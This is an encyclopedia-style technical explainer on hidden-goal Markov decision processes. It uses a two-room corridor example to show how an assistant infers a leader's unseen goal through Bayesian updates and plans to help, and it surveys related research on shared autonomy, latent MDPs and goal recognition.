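# Hidden-goal Markov decision processes: how an assistant plans when it cannot see the leader's goal

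## The task of helping a leader whose goal cannot be seen

A hidden-goal Markov decision process (HGMDP) is a mathematical model of an assistant helping a leader who is pursuing a goal the assistant cannot see. The assistant observes the surroundings and everything the leader does. It has to work out the goal from the leader's behaviour as it tries to make the leader's task easier. A group of computer scientists centred on Oregon State University developed the model between 2006 and 2014, with desktop software, smart homes and the care of people with dementia in mind. Papers on the subject call the leader the agent, the user or the human.

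A small example contains all the parts of the problem. A corridor has room A at its left end and room B at its right end, and both doors are shut. The leader stands in the middle, two steps from either door, and intends to work in one of the rooms, but the assistant isn't told which. The assistant controls an electric latch that can open either door, but it works only once, and opening one door locks the other. Before each step the leader takes, the assistant gets a turn, when it can use the latch or do nothing, which the literature calls a noop.

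If the assistant opens the right door, the leader walks in. If it opens no door, the leader has to open the right one by hand, a small nuisance. If it opens the wrong door, the leader finds the right one locked and has to look for a key.

The story is similar to the "doorman" problem in Fern and Tadepalli (2010), *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, but smaller. In the doorman problem, the leader crosses a grid of cells separated by doors to fetch something, and the assistant opens doors ahead of the leader. A wrong guess does harm in the corridor, whereas a wrong guess by the doorman leaves the leader no worse off than having no assistant.

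### Planning when the goal is known

Suppose first that the leader has announced room A. The assistant then faces a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model for making a series of decisions whose outcomes may be uncertain. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP by its states, actions, transition function and reward function.

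A state is a full description of the situation at one moment. In the corridor it consists of the leader's position (at either door, one step short of either door, or in the middle) and the condition of the latch (unused, A open or B open), which makes fifteen combinations. The actions are the assistant's three options, which are open A, open B and noop. The assistant treats the leader's steps as part of how the world responds, not as actions.

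The transition function gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. If a leader heading for A always walks straight there, a noop in the middle of the corridor leads with probability 1 to a state where the leader is one step further left. If the leader goes the other way one time in ten, the same noop leads left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1.

A reward is a number that measures how good or bad a move is. In this example, the leader gets a reward of −1 for every step, another −1 for opening a shut door by hand, and −3 for getting through a locked door. Working the latch has a reward of 0. The assistant tries to make the expected total reward as high as possible, which here means as close to zero as possible. Kaelbling and colleagues also allow a discount factor, a number that makes later rewards count for less, but a walk down a corridor is short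 enough not to need one.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. Once the assistant knows that the leader wants A and is standing one step from the door, it does not matter how the leader got there.

A policy is a rule that says what to do in each state, for instance "open A on the first turn, then do nothing". The value of a state under a policy, written V, is the total reward that the assistant can expect from that state onwards if it follows the policy. The Q-function answers a slightly different question: how much reward can the assistant expect if it takes a particular action now and acts as well as possible afterwards? For the best policy the two fit together like this:

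Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′), and V(s) = the largest Q(s, a) over all actions a

Here R(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a in state s, T(s, a, s′) is the probability that this action leads to state s′, and the sum runs over every next state. In the corridor, the immediate reward includes the penalty for the leader's move that follows the assistant's action.

The arithmetic is short if the leader never strays. Take the assistant's last turn, with the leader one step from door A and the latch unused. Opening A leaves only the final step to pay for, so its Q-value is −1. A noop adds the nuisance of the door handle and comes to −2. Opening B locks door A and comes to −4. The best of these is −1, so that is the value of the state. One turn earlier, with the leader still in the middle, a noop costs one step and leads to that state, for a total of −2. Working through the other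 cases gives these Q-values for the first turn:

| Assistant's first action | Leader wants A | Leader wants B |
|---|---|---|
| Open A (locks B) | −2 | −5 |
| Open B (locks A) | −5 | −2 |
| Noop | −2 | −2 |

Doing nothing scores as well as opening the correct door because the figures are for an assistant that knows the goal and will open the correct door one step later. That assistant can find its best action in the column for that goal, but if the leader doesn't announce the goal, an assistant can't tell which column to use.

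### What changes when the goal is hidden

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes an MDP as the simplified case in which the agent's observation reveals the state of its environment. Without that assumption, the model becomes a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which adds a set of possible observations and a function that gives the probability of each one. Kaelbling and colleagues use the example of a robot finding its way around an office building, where a corridor sometimes looks like a corner. The assistant sees much more clearly than that robot. It can see the leader's position, every step and the latch, and the only thing it can't see is which room the leader wants.

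Because the assistant cannot see the goal, its policy has to depend on the history, meaning all the situations and actions so far. Suppose the leader may start anywhere in the corridor, and the assistant now sees the leader standing one step from door A. If the leader has just walked there from the middle, the goal is more likely to be room A than if the leader started on that spot, even though the current situation looks the same. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) stress this dependence on history in their definition in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*.

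Histories get longer with every turn, so a rule that covered each possible history separately would soon be unmanageable. The rule instead uses the assistant's belief, which in this setting is a probability for each possible goal, given everything the assistant has seen. With two rooms, a single number is enough, because the probabilities of A and B add up to 1.

Say the leader starts in the middle, is equally likely to want either room, and steps towards the chosen room nine times in ten, regardless of what happened before. The belief in A starts at 50 per cent. One step to the left raises it to 90 per cent, and a step back to the middle returns it to 50. (Equal odds at the start are a modelling choice, and *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) makes the same one.)

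At that point the assistant can forget that the leader went left and came back. The position, the latch and the odds on each room are the same as if the leader had not moved, so every action has the same prospects. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. Kaelbling and colleagues give the general result that once an agent has computed its belief properly, no further detail about its past actions or observations would add any information about the current state. If real leaders stray more often than the assumed one time in ten, the assistant can still compute the odds, but they will no longer summarize the evidence accurately.

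An assistant that keeps only the most likely goal loses track of how uncertain it is. Kaelbling and colleagues find the equivalent shortcut for their robot insufficient in general, because an agent has to take its uncertainty into account. Room A is the most likely goal whether the assistant's belief in it is 51 per cent or 99 per cent, but using up a latch that works only once is much riskier at 51 per cent.

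Beliefs in a general POMDP can also change because the hidden state itself changes, which does not happen in the corridor. In one example from the 1998 paper, a robot is somewhere in a row of four squares, one of which is its destination. It starts with equal odds on the other three. After trying twice to move east without seeing the destination, it assigns a probability of about 74 per cent to the easternmost square, partly because not seeing the destination is informative and partly because it has probably moved. The leader's goal stays fixed until the episode ends, so the assistant's belief changes only when the leader does something informative.

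Once the assistant has a belief about the leader's goal, its problem is again something like an MDP. Each state is now a visible situation together with a belief, and a policy assigns an action to each such pair. Value and Q-function keep their meanings, except that the expected reward is now an average over the goals, weighted by the belief. The drawback is that the corridor's fifteen states become infinitely many, because a probability can take any value between 0 and 1.

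### A shared reward and unshared information

Every reward in the corridor measures the leader's trouble. The assistant has no preference of its own between the rooms, so it does well exactly when the leader does. Fern and colleagues describe this as a shared objective, with all rewards viewed from the leader's perspective. The leader knows the goal, but the assistant has only a belief about it. Both lose when the assistant guesses wrong, unlike poker players, who also hide information but profit from each other's mistakes. The wider family of assistance games, in which the leader may also act to inform the assistant, has the same combination of a shared objective and unequal information. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), for example, both players have the same reward function, but only the human observes the part that specifies the goal.

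If both sides would gain from the assistant knowing the goal, the leader could presumably just say "room A". Sometimes that is the best solution, and the model can allow for it by making a question one of the assistant's actions. But in 2010 Fern and Tadepalli thought direct communication was often difficult because of the "language mismatch" between people and computers. Their two alternatives were to help with the most likely goal or to take actions that help with many goals at once. The language mismatch is a weaker reason today. Questions also take time, as Kaelbling and colleagues note for their robot, and this reason has weakened less. A leader who has to answer a question at every door may well prefer to open the doors without help.

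Assistance also differs from imitation. A program that learns from demonstrations watches a person so that it can do the same task itself. Fern and colleagues compare their assistant to a secretary, who learns the boss's habits to be useful but is not expected to replace the boss. The assistant in the corridor could not take over anyway, because it can work a latch but cannot walk into a room and do the leader's job.

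### Where the model came from

Assistants built on these ideas existed before the general model did. Boger, Poupart and colleagues (2005), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Task Assistance for Persons with Dementia*, modelled handwashing both as an MDP and as a POMDP, for a system that prompts people through the task. The goal is known, but the system cannot observe how responsive the person is. Another system, Electric Elves, took over office chores such as rescheduling a meeting that its user seemed likely to miss. Both systems used a POMDP designed for their particular task.

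Alan Fern, Sriraam Natarajan, Kshitij Judah and Prasad Tadepalli wanted a general framework for such systems. Their first paper, *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2006), proposed an "assistant POMDP" in which only the leader's goal was hidden. The model used costs to be minimized where later papers use rewards, and it let the assistant take several actions in a row before handing the turn back to the leader with a noop. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues kept the title and the term for a 2007 conference paper. Fern and Tadepalli introduced the name "hidden-goal MDP" in 2010, when they studied how hard such problems are to solve. All four published the full account in 2014 under the original title, with a formal definition in nine components.

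Robotics researchers have since used the name "hidden-goal Markov decision process". *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) assumes that the robot is uncertain only about the user's goal, and it credits Fern and Tadepalli with studying that case.

Fern and colleagues had mostly domestic and clerical uses in mind. They described desktop assistants that store and retrieve files, filter spam and sort email, and smart homes that open doors and switch on appliances. They also mentioned help with daily chores for people with disabilities, and the earlier papers mentioned people with dementia. A goal in these settings might be a destination folder or a dish to cook. A general model was attractive because a developer would no longer need to write a rule for every situation. Instead, the developer would describe the setting and the leader, or supply a way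 to learn these descriptions, and the program would calculate whether any help was worth giving.

The 2014 paper concedes that simpler, purpose-built programs could have handled its test problems. The argument for the general model is therefore that it might save design work across many applications, and one successful assistant, or even three, is not enough to settle whether it does.

*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) addresses much the same problem in robotics. A person and a robot share control, and the person's goal might be to open the oven, clean a plate or pour coffee. The paper divides the robot's job into determining which goals are likely in the current scene, inferring which of them the person has, and moving to help with it. Fern and colleagues assumed that a designer had already done the first part by writing down a finite list of goals. In the corridor example, that list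 has two goals.

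## The goal as a hidden part of the state, compared with an observed goal

In their full definition, from 2014, Fern and colleagues write a hidden-goal MDP as a list of nine components: (S, G, A, A′, T, R, π, I_S, I_G). In the corridor, the components look like this:

| Component | Meaning | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| S | States of the visible world | The fifteen combinations of leader's position and latch |
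| G | Finite set of possible goals | Room A, room B |
| A | Leader's actions | Step left, step right |
| A′ | Assistant's actions | Open A, open B, noop |
| T | Probability of each next state, given the state, the goal and an action by either party | A step left moves the leader one place left |
| R | Reward for an action, given the state and the goal | −1 per step, plus a further −1 or −3 if the leader's own door is shut or locked |
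| π | Leader's policy: probability of each leader action, given the state and the goal | Nine times in ten, a step towards the chosen room |
| I_S | Probability of each starting state | The middle, for certain |
| I_G | Probability of each goal | 50 per cent each |

With a known goal, it was enough to treat the leader's steps as part of how the world responds. The full definition gives the leader its own set of actions and its own policy, π. The policy doesn't have to be good. The definition also covers a leader who dawdles or habitually takes the long way round, provided that π gives the leader's actions the right probabilities.

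The goal affects the reward as well as the leader's behaviour. If the leader wants room A, stepping up to door A while it is shut has a reward of −2, made up of −1 for the step and −1 for the handle. If the leader wants room B and has strayed there, the reward is −1. The goal can also affect the transition function T. This is less intuitive, because a step to the left has the same result whatever the leader wants. Fern and colleagues allow it mainly so that the model can include simple communication. For example, if the corridor had a button that lit a lamp over the room the leader wanted, the result of pressing it would depend on the goal.

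An episode starts with two random draws, a state from I_S and a goal from I_G. Suppose they give the middle of the corridor and room A. The leader knows both, but the assistant knows only the first. The assistant does nothing on its first turn, and the leader steps left. The assistant then opens door A. The leader takes the second step and walks in, which ends the episode with a total reward of −2. If the leader had strayed to the right at first, the state would have been different but the goal would still have been room A. The next draw from I_G comes at the start of the next episode. (An episode can also end because it reaches a fixed maximum length, called the horizon.)

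The assistant's policy depends on the history of states and actions so far, which includes neither the goal nor any reward. The definition also allows an assistant to maximize the worst-case total reward instead of the expected total reward.

### One decision process for each goal

If the goal is fixed at some value g, what remains is an ordinary MDP for the assistant, M(g). Each of its transitions covers a full round, in which the assistant acts and the leader replies:

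T_g(s, a′, s″) = Σ T(s, g, a′, s′) π(a | s′, g) T(s′, g, a, s″)

R_g(s, a′) = R(s, g, a′) + Σ T(s, g, a′, s′) π(a | s′, g) R(s′, g, a)

Here a′ is the assistant's action, s′ is the state it produces, a is the leader's reply, and s″ is the state at the assistant's next turn. Both sums run over every s′ and a. The corridor has two such processes, M(A) and M(B), with the same fifteen states and three assistant actions. A noop in the middle leads to the left with probability 0.9 in M(A) and 0.1 in M(B).

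An assistant that knows the goal can solve M(g) and then choose its actions from the current state and the goal alone. An oracle assistant is an imagined assistant that always knows the goal, and it serves as a benchmark for real ones. No real assistant can have a higher expected reward, because the oracle could ignore what it knows and copy the real one. Fern and colleagues expect an assistant that is uncertain about the goal to fall short of the oracle in most cases.

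Hiding the goal does not change any M(g). Each episode takes place in one of them, but the assistant cannot see which. The problem can also be written as a single POMDP in which each state pairs a visible state with a goal. The corridor has thirty such pairs.

In *RL for Latent MDPs*, Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2021) study the general case of this arrangement, in which one of M processes is chosen at random at the start of each episode. They contrast it with problems that are fully observed because the agent learns at the start which process it is in.

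*RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable* (2024) points out that without that announcement, the visible state is no longer Markov, even though the hidden part never changes. Suppose the leader is again one step from door A. If the episode began there, the leader will go left next with probability 0.5. If the leader got there by a step from the middle, the belief in A is 90 per cent, and the probability is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. A rule based only on the visible state has to treat the two cases alike.

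Kwon and colleagues show that when rewards are never negative, the best policy without memory earns at least 1/M of what the best policy with memory earns, where M is the number of processes, one for each goal. A policy without memory can follow the best policy for the process that contributes most to the total, and whatever it earns in the other processes can only add to that. The guarantee is one half with two goals, but only 1 per cent with a hundred destination folders. The typical loss may be much smaller than this bound allows.

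Several other models have much the same structure. *POMDP-lite for Robust Robot Planning under Uncertainty* (Chen, Frazzoli and colleagues, 2016) defines a POMDP-lite as a POMDP whose hidden variables stay constant or change deterministically, and proves that it is equivalent to a set of MDPs, one for each hidden value. Its examples include a driver of unknown behaviour at a junction and a cook whose intended dish the helper doesn't know. *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Doshi-Velez and Konidaris, 2013) introduces a model in which the hidden quantity might be the length of a bat, which stays the same until the agent picks up another bat. The reward function is the same for every bat, whereas a leader's goal changes what counts as success. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) uses a version in which the reward can also depend on the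 hidden parameter. *Planning under Uncertainty for Robotic Tasks with Mixed Observability* (Ong, Png and colleagues) splits the state into a visible and a hidden part and keeps a belief only about the hidden part. In the corridor, the assistant would then track one known state and one probability instead of a distribution over thirty pairs. The hidden part can change in any way, so this model is as general as a POMDP.

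### Why the assistant does not see the reward

The assistant knows the reward function but doesn't observe the reward after each move during the episode. It can still try to maximize reward by calculating what an action would be worth under each goal and averaging the results.

If the assistant saw the rewards, the goal might not stay hidden for long. In the latent MDPs of Kwon and colleagues, the agent does see its rewards, and it updates the probability of each process according to how well that process predicts the latest reward and the latest state. Suppose that the rewards in the corridor were −1 for a step towards the chosen room and −2 for a step away from it. The leader starts in the middle and steps left. From the step alone, the assistant's belief in room A is 90 per cent. If the assistant also sees a reward of −1, the belief is 100 per cent, because the same step would have scored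 −2 under goal B.

An assistant that can see its rewards might not even need to watch the leader. It could learn by trial and error, repeating whatever scored well, which largely removes the problem of inferring the goal from the leader's behaviour. Showing the assistant a reward that is the same under every goal is harmless, because it doesn't help identify the goal. Showing it the total reward after an episode ends is also harmless, at least for that episode, because the assistant can no longer act on it and the next episode starts with a newly drawn goal.

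*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a related problem, in which a robot helps a person who chooses repeatedly among several options with unknown rewards. The robot sees which options the person picks but not the rewards. Its task is harder than that of the assistant in the corridor because the person doesn't know the rewards at first either, so their early choices are weak evidence of what they would want on reflection.

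Some collaborative robots do see rewards. In *RILI* (Parekh, Habibian and Losey, 2022), a robot passes blocks to a person building a tower and uses its past rewards to infer the person's hidden strategy. If it scored well when it pushed the purple block closest to the person, perhaps the person builds from the bottom up. The rewards don't reveal a hidden goal because they measure success at the robot's own goal, which is to get the person to build a particular tower.

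### A goal given, guessed or left uncertain

A goal-conditioned policy takes the goal as an input. Murphy (2026), in *A note on goal-based hierarchical RL*, describes an earlier design of this type with the policy π(a | z, g), where z is the agent's memory of what it has observed and g is a goal supplied from outside. This agent may be unsure about its surroundings, but it knows its goal. Murphy then proposes an agent that chooses its own goals and also knows them, and contrasts this with discovering goals in recorded demonstrations, where the goal is a "latent explanation" of someone else's behaviour.

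The assistant's position is closer to that of the person studying the recordings. The leader in the corridor and the oracle assistant both have goal-conditioned policies. A real assistant can store the best policy for each of M(A) and M(B), but it doesn't know which goal g to condition on.

One solution is to guess the goal and then treat the guess as known. In a common version, which roboticists call "predict-then-act", the robot waits until it is confident enough about one goal and then helps with that goal alone. The drawback is that help can come late. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* tested such a method on a robot arm that a person steers to pick up a bite of food from a plate. The method took 29.4 seconds on average to reach its confidence threshold, and it helped for only 31 per cent of the time. Lowering the threshold would bring help sooner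 but make more of the guesses wrong.

*SIFToM* (Ying, Liu and colleagues, 2024) formulates its problem as a mixed-observability MDP in which the person's goal is hidden. Its robot has to work out what a person wants from muffled or mispronounced speech, for example whether somebody making a salad has asked for a tomato or a potato. It combines the sound with what the person is doing, calculates a probability for each possible task, and carries out the most likely one, regardless of how certain it is. In simulated household tasks it picked the right one in 74 per cent of trials, compared with 80 per cent for human listeners and 64 per cent for a system that used only a speech transcript. The robot arm in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* also acts on a single inferred goal, but the person can override its help.

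The assistant in an HGMDP instead keeps the goal as a latent variable, so the probabilities of all the goals affect its choice of action. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2026) uses the full belief in this way to decide how much a robot should help. The robot's movement is (1 − γ)h + γw, where h is the person's input, w is the movement an expert program would make, and γ runs from 0 (the person has full control) to 1 (the program does). The system computes γ from the state, the nearby obstacles and the probability of every goal.

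Choosing γ using the whole belief is at least as good as choosing it for the most likely goal, because the best γ is by definition the one with the highest expected value across the goals. The two choices are equally good if every goal calls for the same amount of help. Farhadi and colleagues' formula for the advantage over guessing the goal actually measures the loss compared with knowing it. In their experiments, when the goal was highly uncertain, the system finished tasks 23 per cent faster than methods that infer the goal first and then assist. Some of that gain may come instead from training the inference and the control together.

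Shen, Hu and Zhang note in *Proactive Assistance Agent with Online Goal Recognition* that researchers in automated planning have studied goal recognition widely but have done much less work on deciding when and how to assist once an agent has some idea of the goal.

### Followers with and without the goal in ColorGrid

*ColorGrid* (2025) allows a direct comparison between helpers that know the goal and helpers that don't. It is a simulated world of 32 by 32 squares, a tenth of which contain blocks in three colours. At any moment one colour is the goal. When either the leader or the follower (the assistant) collects a block of that colour, both get a reward of 1. When either collects any other block, both lose 1. The goal colour has about a 2 per cent chance of switching on each step. The leader always knows the colour, while the follower either gets it as an input or has to work it out by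 watching the leader.

Both agents are neural networks that learn separately through independent proximal policy optimization, a standard trial-and-error method. Training uses the reward to adjust the follower's network, but the reward is not an input when the network chooses a move.

Even with the goal visible to both, training could fail. The paper tried phasing in the penalty for wrong blocks, from nothing at 4 million training steps to its full size at 10 million, out of 80 million in all. It also tried a second training task, which was to predict the current goal colour. These are the total rewards over 128 steps when both agents knew the goal:

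| Penalty for wrong blocks | Goal-prediction task | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Phased in | Yes | 48.8 |
| Phased in | No | 32.8 |
| Full from the start | Yes | −0.7 |
| Full from the start | No | −1.0 |

When mistakes carried the full penalty from the start of training, the agents learned to avoid all blocks. A randomly chosen block gives a reward of −1/3 on average, so an agent that hasn't yet learned to use the goal colour does best by touching nothing, and then it never learns that touching the right colour earns a positive reward.

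The paper tests how a follower learns when it isn't told the goal by pairing a new follower with a leader that has already been trained and frozen. Collecting a wrong block always gave a reward of -1, while a block of the right colour gave 4, 2 or 1, so the average reward for a random block was positive, zero or negative. When the right colour gave 4, the follower picked up every block in its path. When it gave 2, the follower learned to collect the right colour often but still made mistakes. When it gave 1, the follower collected no blocks.

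A much simpler copying baseline did better than all three. It wanders until the leader collects a block, then keeps taking the shortest path to the nearest block of the colour the leader collected last. It guesses the goal without estimating how likely the guess is to be right, which is evidently good enough when the leader is usually competent and the goal rarely switches. Its success also shows that the leader's behaviour contained the information the trained followers needed but had failed to learn to use.

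The hidden goal does not explain all of this. The three followers that were not told the goal trained without a phased-in penalty or a goal-prediction task, and agents that knew the goal also gave up on collecting blocks when the full penalty applied from the start. A more informative experiment phased in the penalty for a follower that was not told the goal and added a further penalty to keep the two agents apart. The follower explored while mistakes carried no penalty, but it stopped collecting blocks once mistakes were penalised. Raising the chance of a goal switch at each step from 0 to 25, 50 or 75 per cent made no significant difference to the reward, so the changing goal cannot be the whole difficulty either.

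A follower that first trained for 80 million steps with the goal visible did better after the goal was hidden than one that started from scratch. Presumably it had already learned how to get to blocks and that one colour was worth having, so it only had to learn where to look to find out which colour.

These are small experiments. Each score in the table is an average over three training runs with different random seeds, and the three patterns among followers not told the goal come from one seed each. The paper states that it favoured many kinds of experiment over many repetitions. As of early December 2026, no later paper appears to have reported new results on ColorGrid. The original paper also did not test an assistant that keeps explicit probabilities for the three colours, so its results are better evidence about one training method than about hidden-goal planning.

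### What the definition takes for granted

An HGMDP assumes that the goal stays fixed, whereas ColorGrid lets it change partway through. The HGMDP definition also assumes that the assistant has a complete, finite list of possible goals. Fern and colleagues expect that the assistant will often start with only this list and have to estimate the leader's policy and the probabilities of the goals from experience.

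Fern and colleagues also assume that the assistant sees the whole state of the world except the goal. They regard this as a simplification, which could be dropped by treating the world itself as partly hidden. An assistant in a smart home with a broken door sensor would then need beliefs about both the door and the leader's goal.

Strictly alternating turns are another simplification. The 2014 paper says the model can easily let one side take several actions in a row, but it leaves help given during the leader's action to future work. It suggests that one can often split an apparently parallel job into separate threads, each with its own assistant and turns. This approach suits a desktop program better than a robot arm under joint control. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, the robot instead sees the person's joystick input before choosing its own,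 and the two inputs then move the arm together.

The least realistic assumption is probably that the leader has no memory. The leader's policy π depends only on the current state and the goal, so a leader in the corridor who has already turned back once is as likely to turn back again as one who has just arrived. If real leaders become more determined after a mistake, a designer can fix the model by adding "has turned back" to the state, because the assistant can see it happen. In 2007, Fern and two of the same colleagues had also studied leaders with subgoals.

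The repair is harder when the leader's decisions also depend on a changing mental state. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models a person whose internal cognitive state is hidden from the assistant and changes as the person takes in new information. The assistant then needs a belief about that state and about the person's cognitive limits. This belief must cover a very large space of possible mental histories instead of two rooms, and standard planning methods often struggle with belief spaces of that size. The memoryless leader is a crude model of a person, but it leaves only the goal hidden.

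## Inferring the goal from the leader's actions

An assistant learns about the goal by comparing how well each possible goal explains what the leader has just done. To do this, it needs a leader model, which is its estimate of π, the probability of each leader action given each goal.

Suppose the leader takes action a in state s. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the new probability of a goal g:

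P(g | history, a) = P(g | history) · P(a | history, g) / P(a | history)

The leader in an HGMDP has no memory, so P(a | history, g) is simply π(a | s, g). The denominator is the same for every goal and only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Writing it as Z, Fern and colleagues get a rule that the assistant can apply after every leader action:

P(g | history) = (1/Z) · P(g | earlier history) · π(a | s, g)

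Before the first action, the belief is just the starting distribution I_G.

### Two rooms, step by step

The leader in the corridor has so far strayed one time in ten. Take a less reliable leader, who steps towards the chosen room two times in three, and a longer corridor, so that several steps are possible before the leader reaches a door. The leader starts with even odds on the two rooms and then steps left, left and right:

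| Leader's step | Weight for room A | Weight for room B | New belief in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 | 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Left | 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 | 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 | 4/5 |
| Right | 4/5 × 1/3 = 4/15 | 1/5 × 2/3 = 2/15 | 2/3 |

Each goal's weight is the old belief in that goal multiplied by the probability of the step under that goal. The new belief in A is A's weight divided by the sum of the two weights.

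Each step to the left doubles the odds that the goal is room A, and each step to the right halves them, so a step to the right cancels exactly one step to the left. The assistant's estimate therefore depends only on how many more steps the leader has taken to the left than to the right. The probability of room A is 80 per cent after two steps to the left, and it is the same after twelve to the left and ten to the right.

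A step away from the goal would mislead the assistant far more if it assumed that the leader never makes mistakes. The assistant would give such a step a probability of 0, so seeing one would rule out the true goal for the rest of the episode, because no later evidence can raise a probability of 0. A sensible leader model therefore gives mistakes a nonzero probability.

Sometimes the assistant sees only that the world has changed, not what the leader did to change it. Fern and colleagues' second rule then adds up all the actions that could have produced the change, by replacing π(a | s, g) with

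Σ π(a | s, g) T(s, a, s′)

where the sum runs over the leader's actions. If the corridor floor were so slippery that one step in ten carried the leader the opposite way, a move to the left would have probability 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.1, or about 0.63, under goal A, and 0.37 under goal B. Seeing the leader end up one place to the left would then raise the belief in A from 50 to 63 per cent instead of 67.

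### Why the assistant's own actions are not evidence

The assistant does not update its belief about the goal after its own turn. It chooses its action from the history alone, without knowing the goal, so the action is equally likely under every goal and its probability cancels out of Bayes' rule.

When the leader model covers both parties, an assistant can easily mistake its own actions for evidence about the leader's goal. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) models a leader who makes a joint plan for themselves and the assistant. An outside observer can treat both players' moves as evidence about that plan. If the assistant did the same, it might conclude from its own inaction so far that the leader wanted something that required no help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues avoid this by treating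 the assistant's moves as interventions, so that only the leader's actions count as evidence.

The exception is when the goal affects how the world responds, as with the button that lights a lamp over the leader's chosen room. The result of a press is then evidence about the goal no matter who pressed the button, so the update must also multiply each goal's probability by the probability of that result under that goal.

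The assistant can also influence what evidence it gets next. If it opens door A and so locks door B, a leader who wants B may turn aside to look for a key, while a leader who wants A will keep walking. The assistant can learn from that reaction if its leader model predicts how leaders behave when a door is locked. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* describes a robot that uses this effect deliberately, by looking for actions that lead to situations where the person's next move would best distinguish between the goals.

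### The Boltzmann model of a nearly rational leader

An assistant could model the leader by counting the actions the leader takes in each state on the way to each goal, since it knows at the end of an episode which goal the leader reached. Fern and colleagues point out that these frequencies converge to the leader's real policy, but often too slowly to help the assistant much early on. They instead start by assuming that the leader is close to rational, which they consider realistic for tasks that are tedious but not difficult, such as clicking through folders.

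The usual way to express this is the Boltzmann model:

π(a | s, g) = exp(β · Q(a, s, g)) / Z(s, g)

Here Q(a, s, g) is the total reward the leader can expect from taking action a and then acting as well as possible towards g, without any assistant. Z(s, g) again makes the probabilities add up to 1. β is the rationality parameter, which Fern and colleagues write as K. At β = 0 the leader chooses at random, and as β grows it becomes more likely to take the best action.

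A step in the wrong direction costs the corridor leader two extra steps, one out and one back, so the two Q-values differ by 2. The probability of a step towards the chosen room is therefore 1 / (1 + exp(−2β)). The table shows what different values of β imply:

| Assumed β | Chance of a step towards the goal | Belief in A after one step left | After two steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
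| 0.35 | 67% | 67% | 80% |
| 1.10 | 90% | 90% | 98.8% |
| 2.00 | 98.2% | 98.2% | 99.97% |

Now suppose that the real leader steps toward the goal two times in three, but the assistant assumes nine times in ten. After two steps to the left, the assistant calculates a chance of roughly one in eighty that the goal is not room A, when the real chance is one in five. If it is set to act once it is 95 per cent sure, it will act at this point. With the correct model, it would wait until left steps outnumbered right steps by five.

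Underrating the leader has the opposite effect. If the leader gets nine actions in ten right but the assistant assumes two in three, the assistant will be only 80 per cent sure of the goal when it could be almost certain, and it will help later than necessary.

One remedy is to treat β as uncertain too, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do. Suppose the assistant gives even odds to the leader making correct moves at a rate of two in three or nine in ten, and the leader goes left, right and left again. An assistant that assumed the higher rate would be 90 per cent sure of room A, but the uncertain one is only 73 per cent sure, because the move right is also evidence that this leader makes more mistakes.

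### Adapting to the individual

Fern and colleagues start with the Boltzmann model and correct it using the leader's observed behaviour. They use a Dirichlet prior, a probability distribution over possible policies that works like a set of imaginary observations. The number α₀ sets how many imaginary observations there are, and the Boltzmann model determines how they are divided among the actions. They then add real observations to the imaginary ones.

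Say α₀ is 10 and the Boltzmann model gives a 90 per cent chance that a leader in the middle who wants room A will step left. The assistant starts as if it had already seen nine steps left and one right. If it then sees this leader step left twelve times and right eight times from the middle on the way to room A, its estimate of the chance of a left step falls to (9 + 12) / (10 + 20), or 70 per cent. With a larger α₀, the estimate would change more slowly.

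The method can also learn preferences between equally good actions, such as always taking the same one of two equally short routes. But it keeps a separate tally for each combination of state and goal, so what the assistant learns at one spot in the corridor does not carry over to the next. In their simulated kitchen, which had far more states than the doorman grid, Fern and colleagues kept the default leader model instead of updating it after each trial.

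*GRAIL* (2026) drops the assumption that the leader is nearly rational. It learns one policy for each goal by imitating demonstrations, then scores how well each policy explains the path so far. This suits leaders with consistent quirks, but it requires demonstrations for every goal before the assistant can start.

### Goal recognition by plan cost

The assistant can also judge a possible goal by working out how much of a detour the leader's actions would be on the way to it. Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner developed this approach in automated planning, and Shen and colleagues adapt it for their proactive assistant, which helps an actor through a grid of locked rooms.

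The assistant infers the goal through subtasks, such as picking up a key or unlocking a door. For each subtask, it compares the cost implied by the leader's movements so far with the lowest possible cost. If the difference is Δ, the subtask gets a weight of exp(−Δ), and the weights are scaled to add up to 1. The assistant makes a similar comparison, based on the number of subtasks still to be done, to measure how well each subtask fits each goal. It then combines the two results to get a probability for every goal. In one example, the leader starts moving towards a blue key that is useful for only one of two goals, and after a few steps the probability of that goal rises from 0.5 to about 0.8.

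When someone picks up a key or opens a door, the best plan for reaching a goal may change, and earlier comparisons between plans no longer apply. The assistant then re-evaluates the plans from the new situation, starting with its current belief about the leader's goal. This keeps the evidence from before the change without penalising the leader for abandoning a route that is no longer the best.

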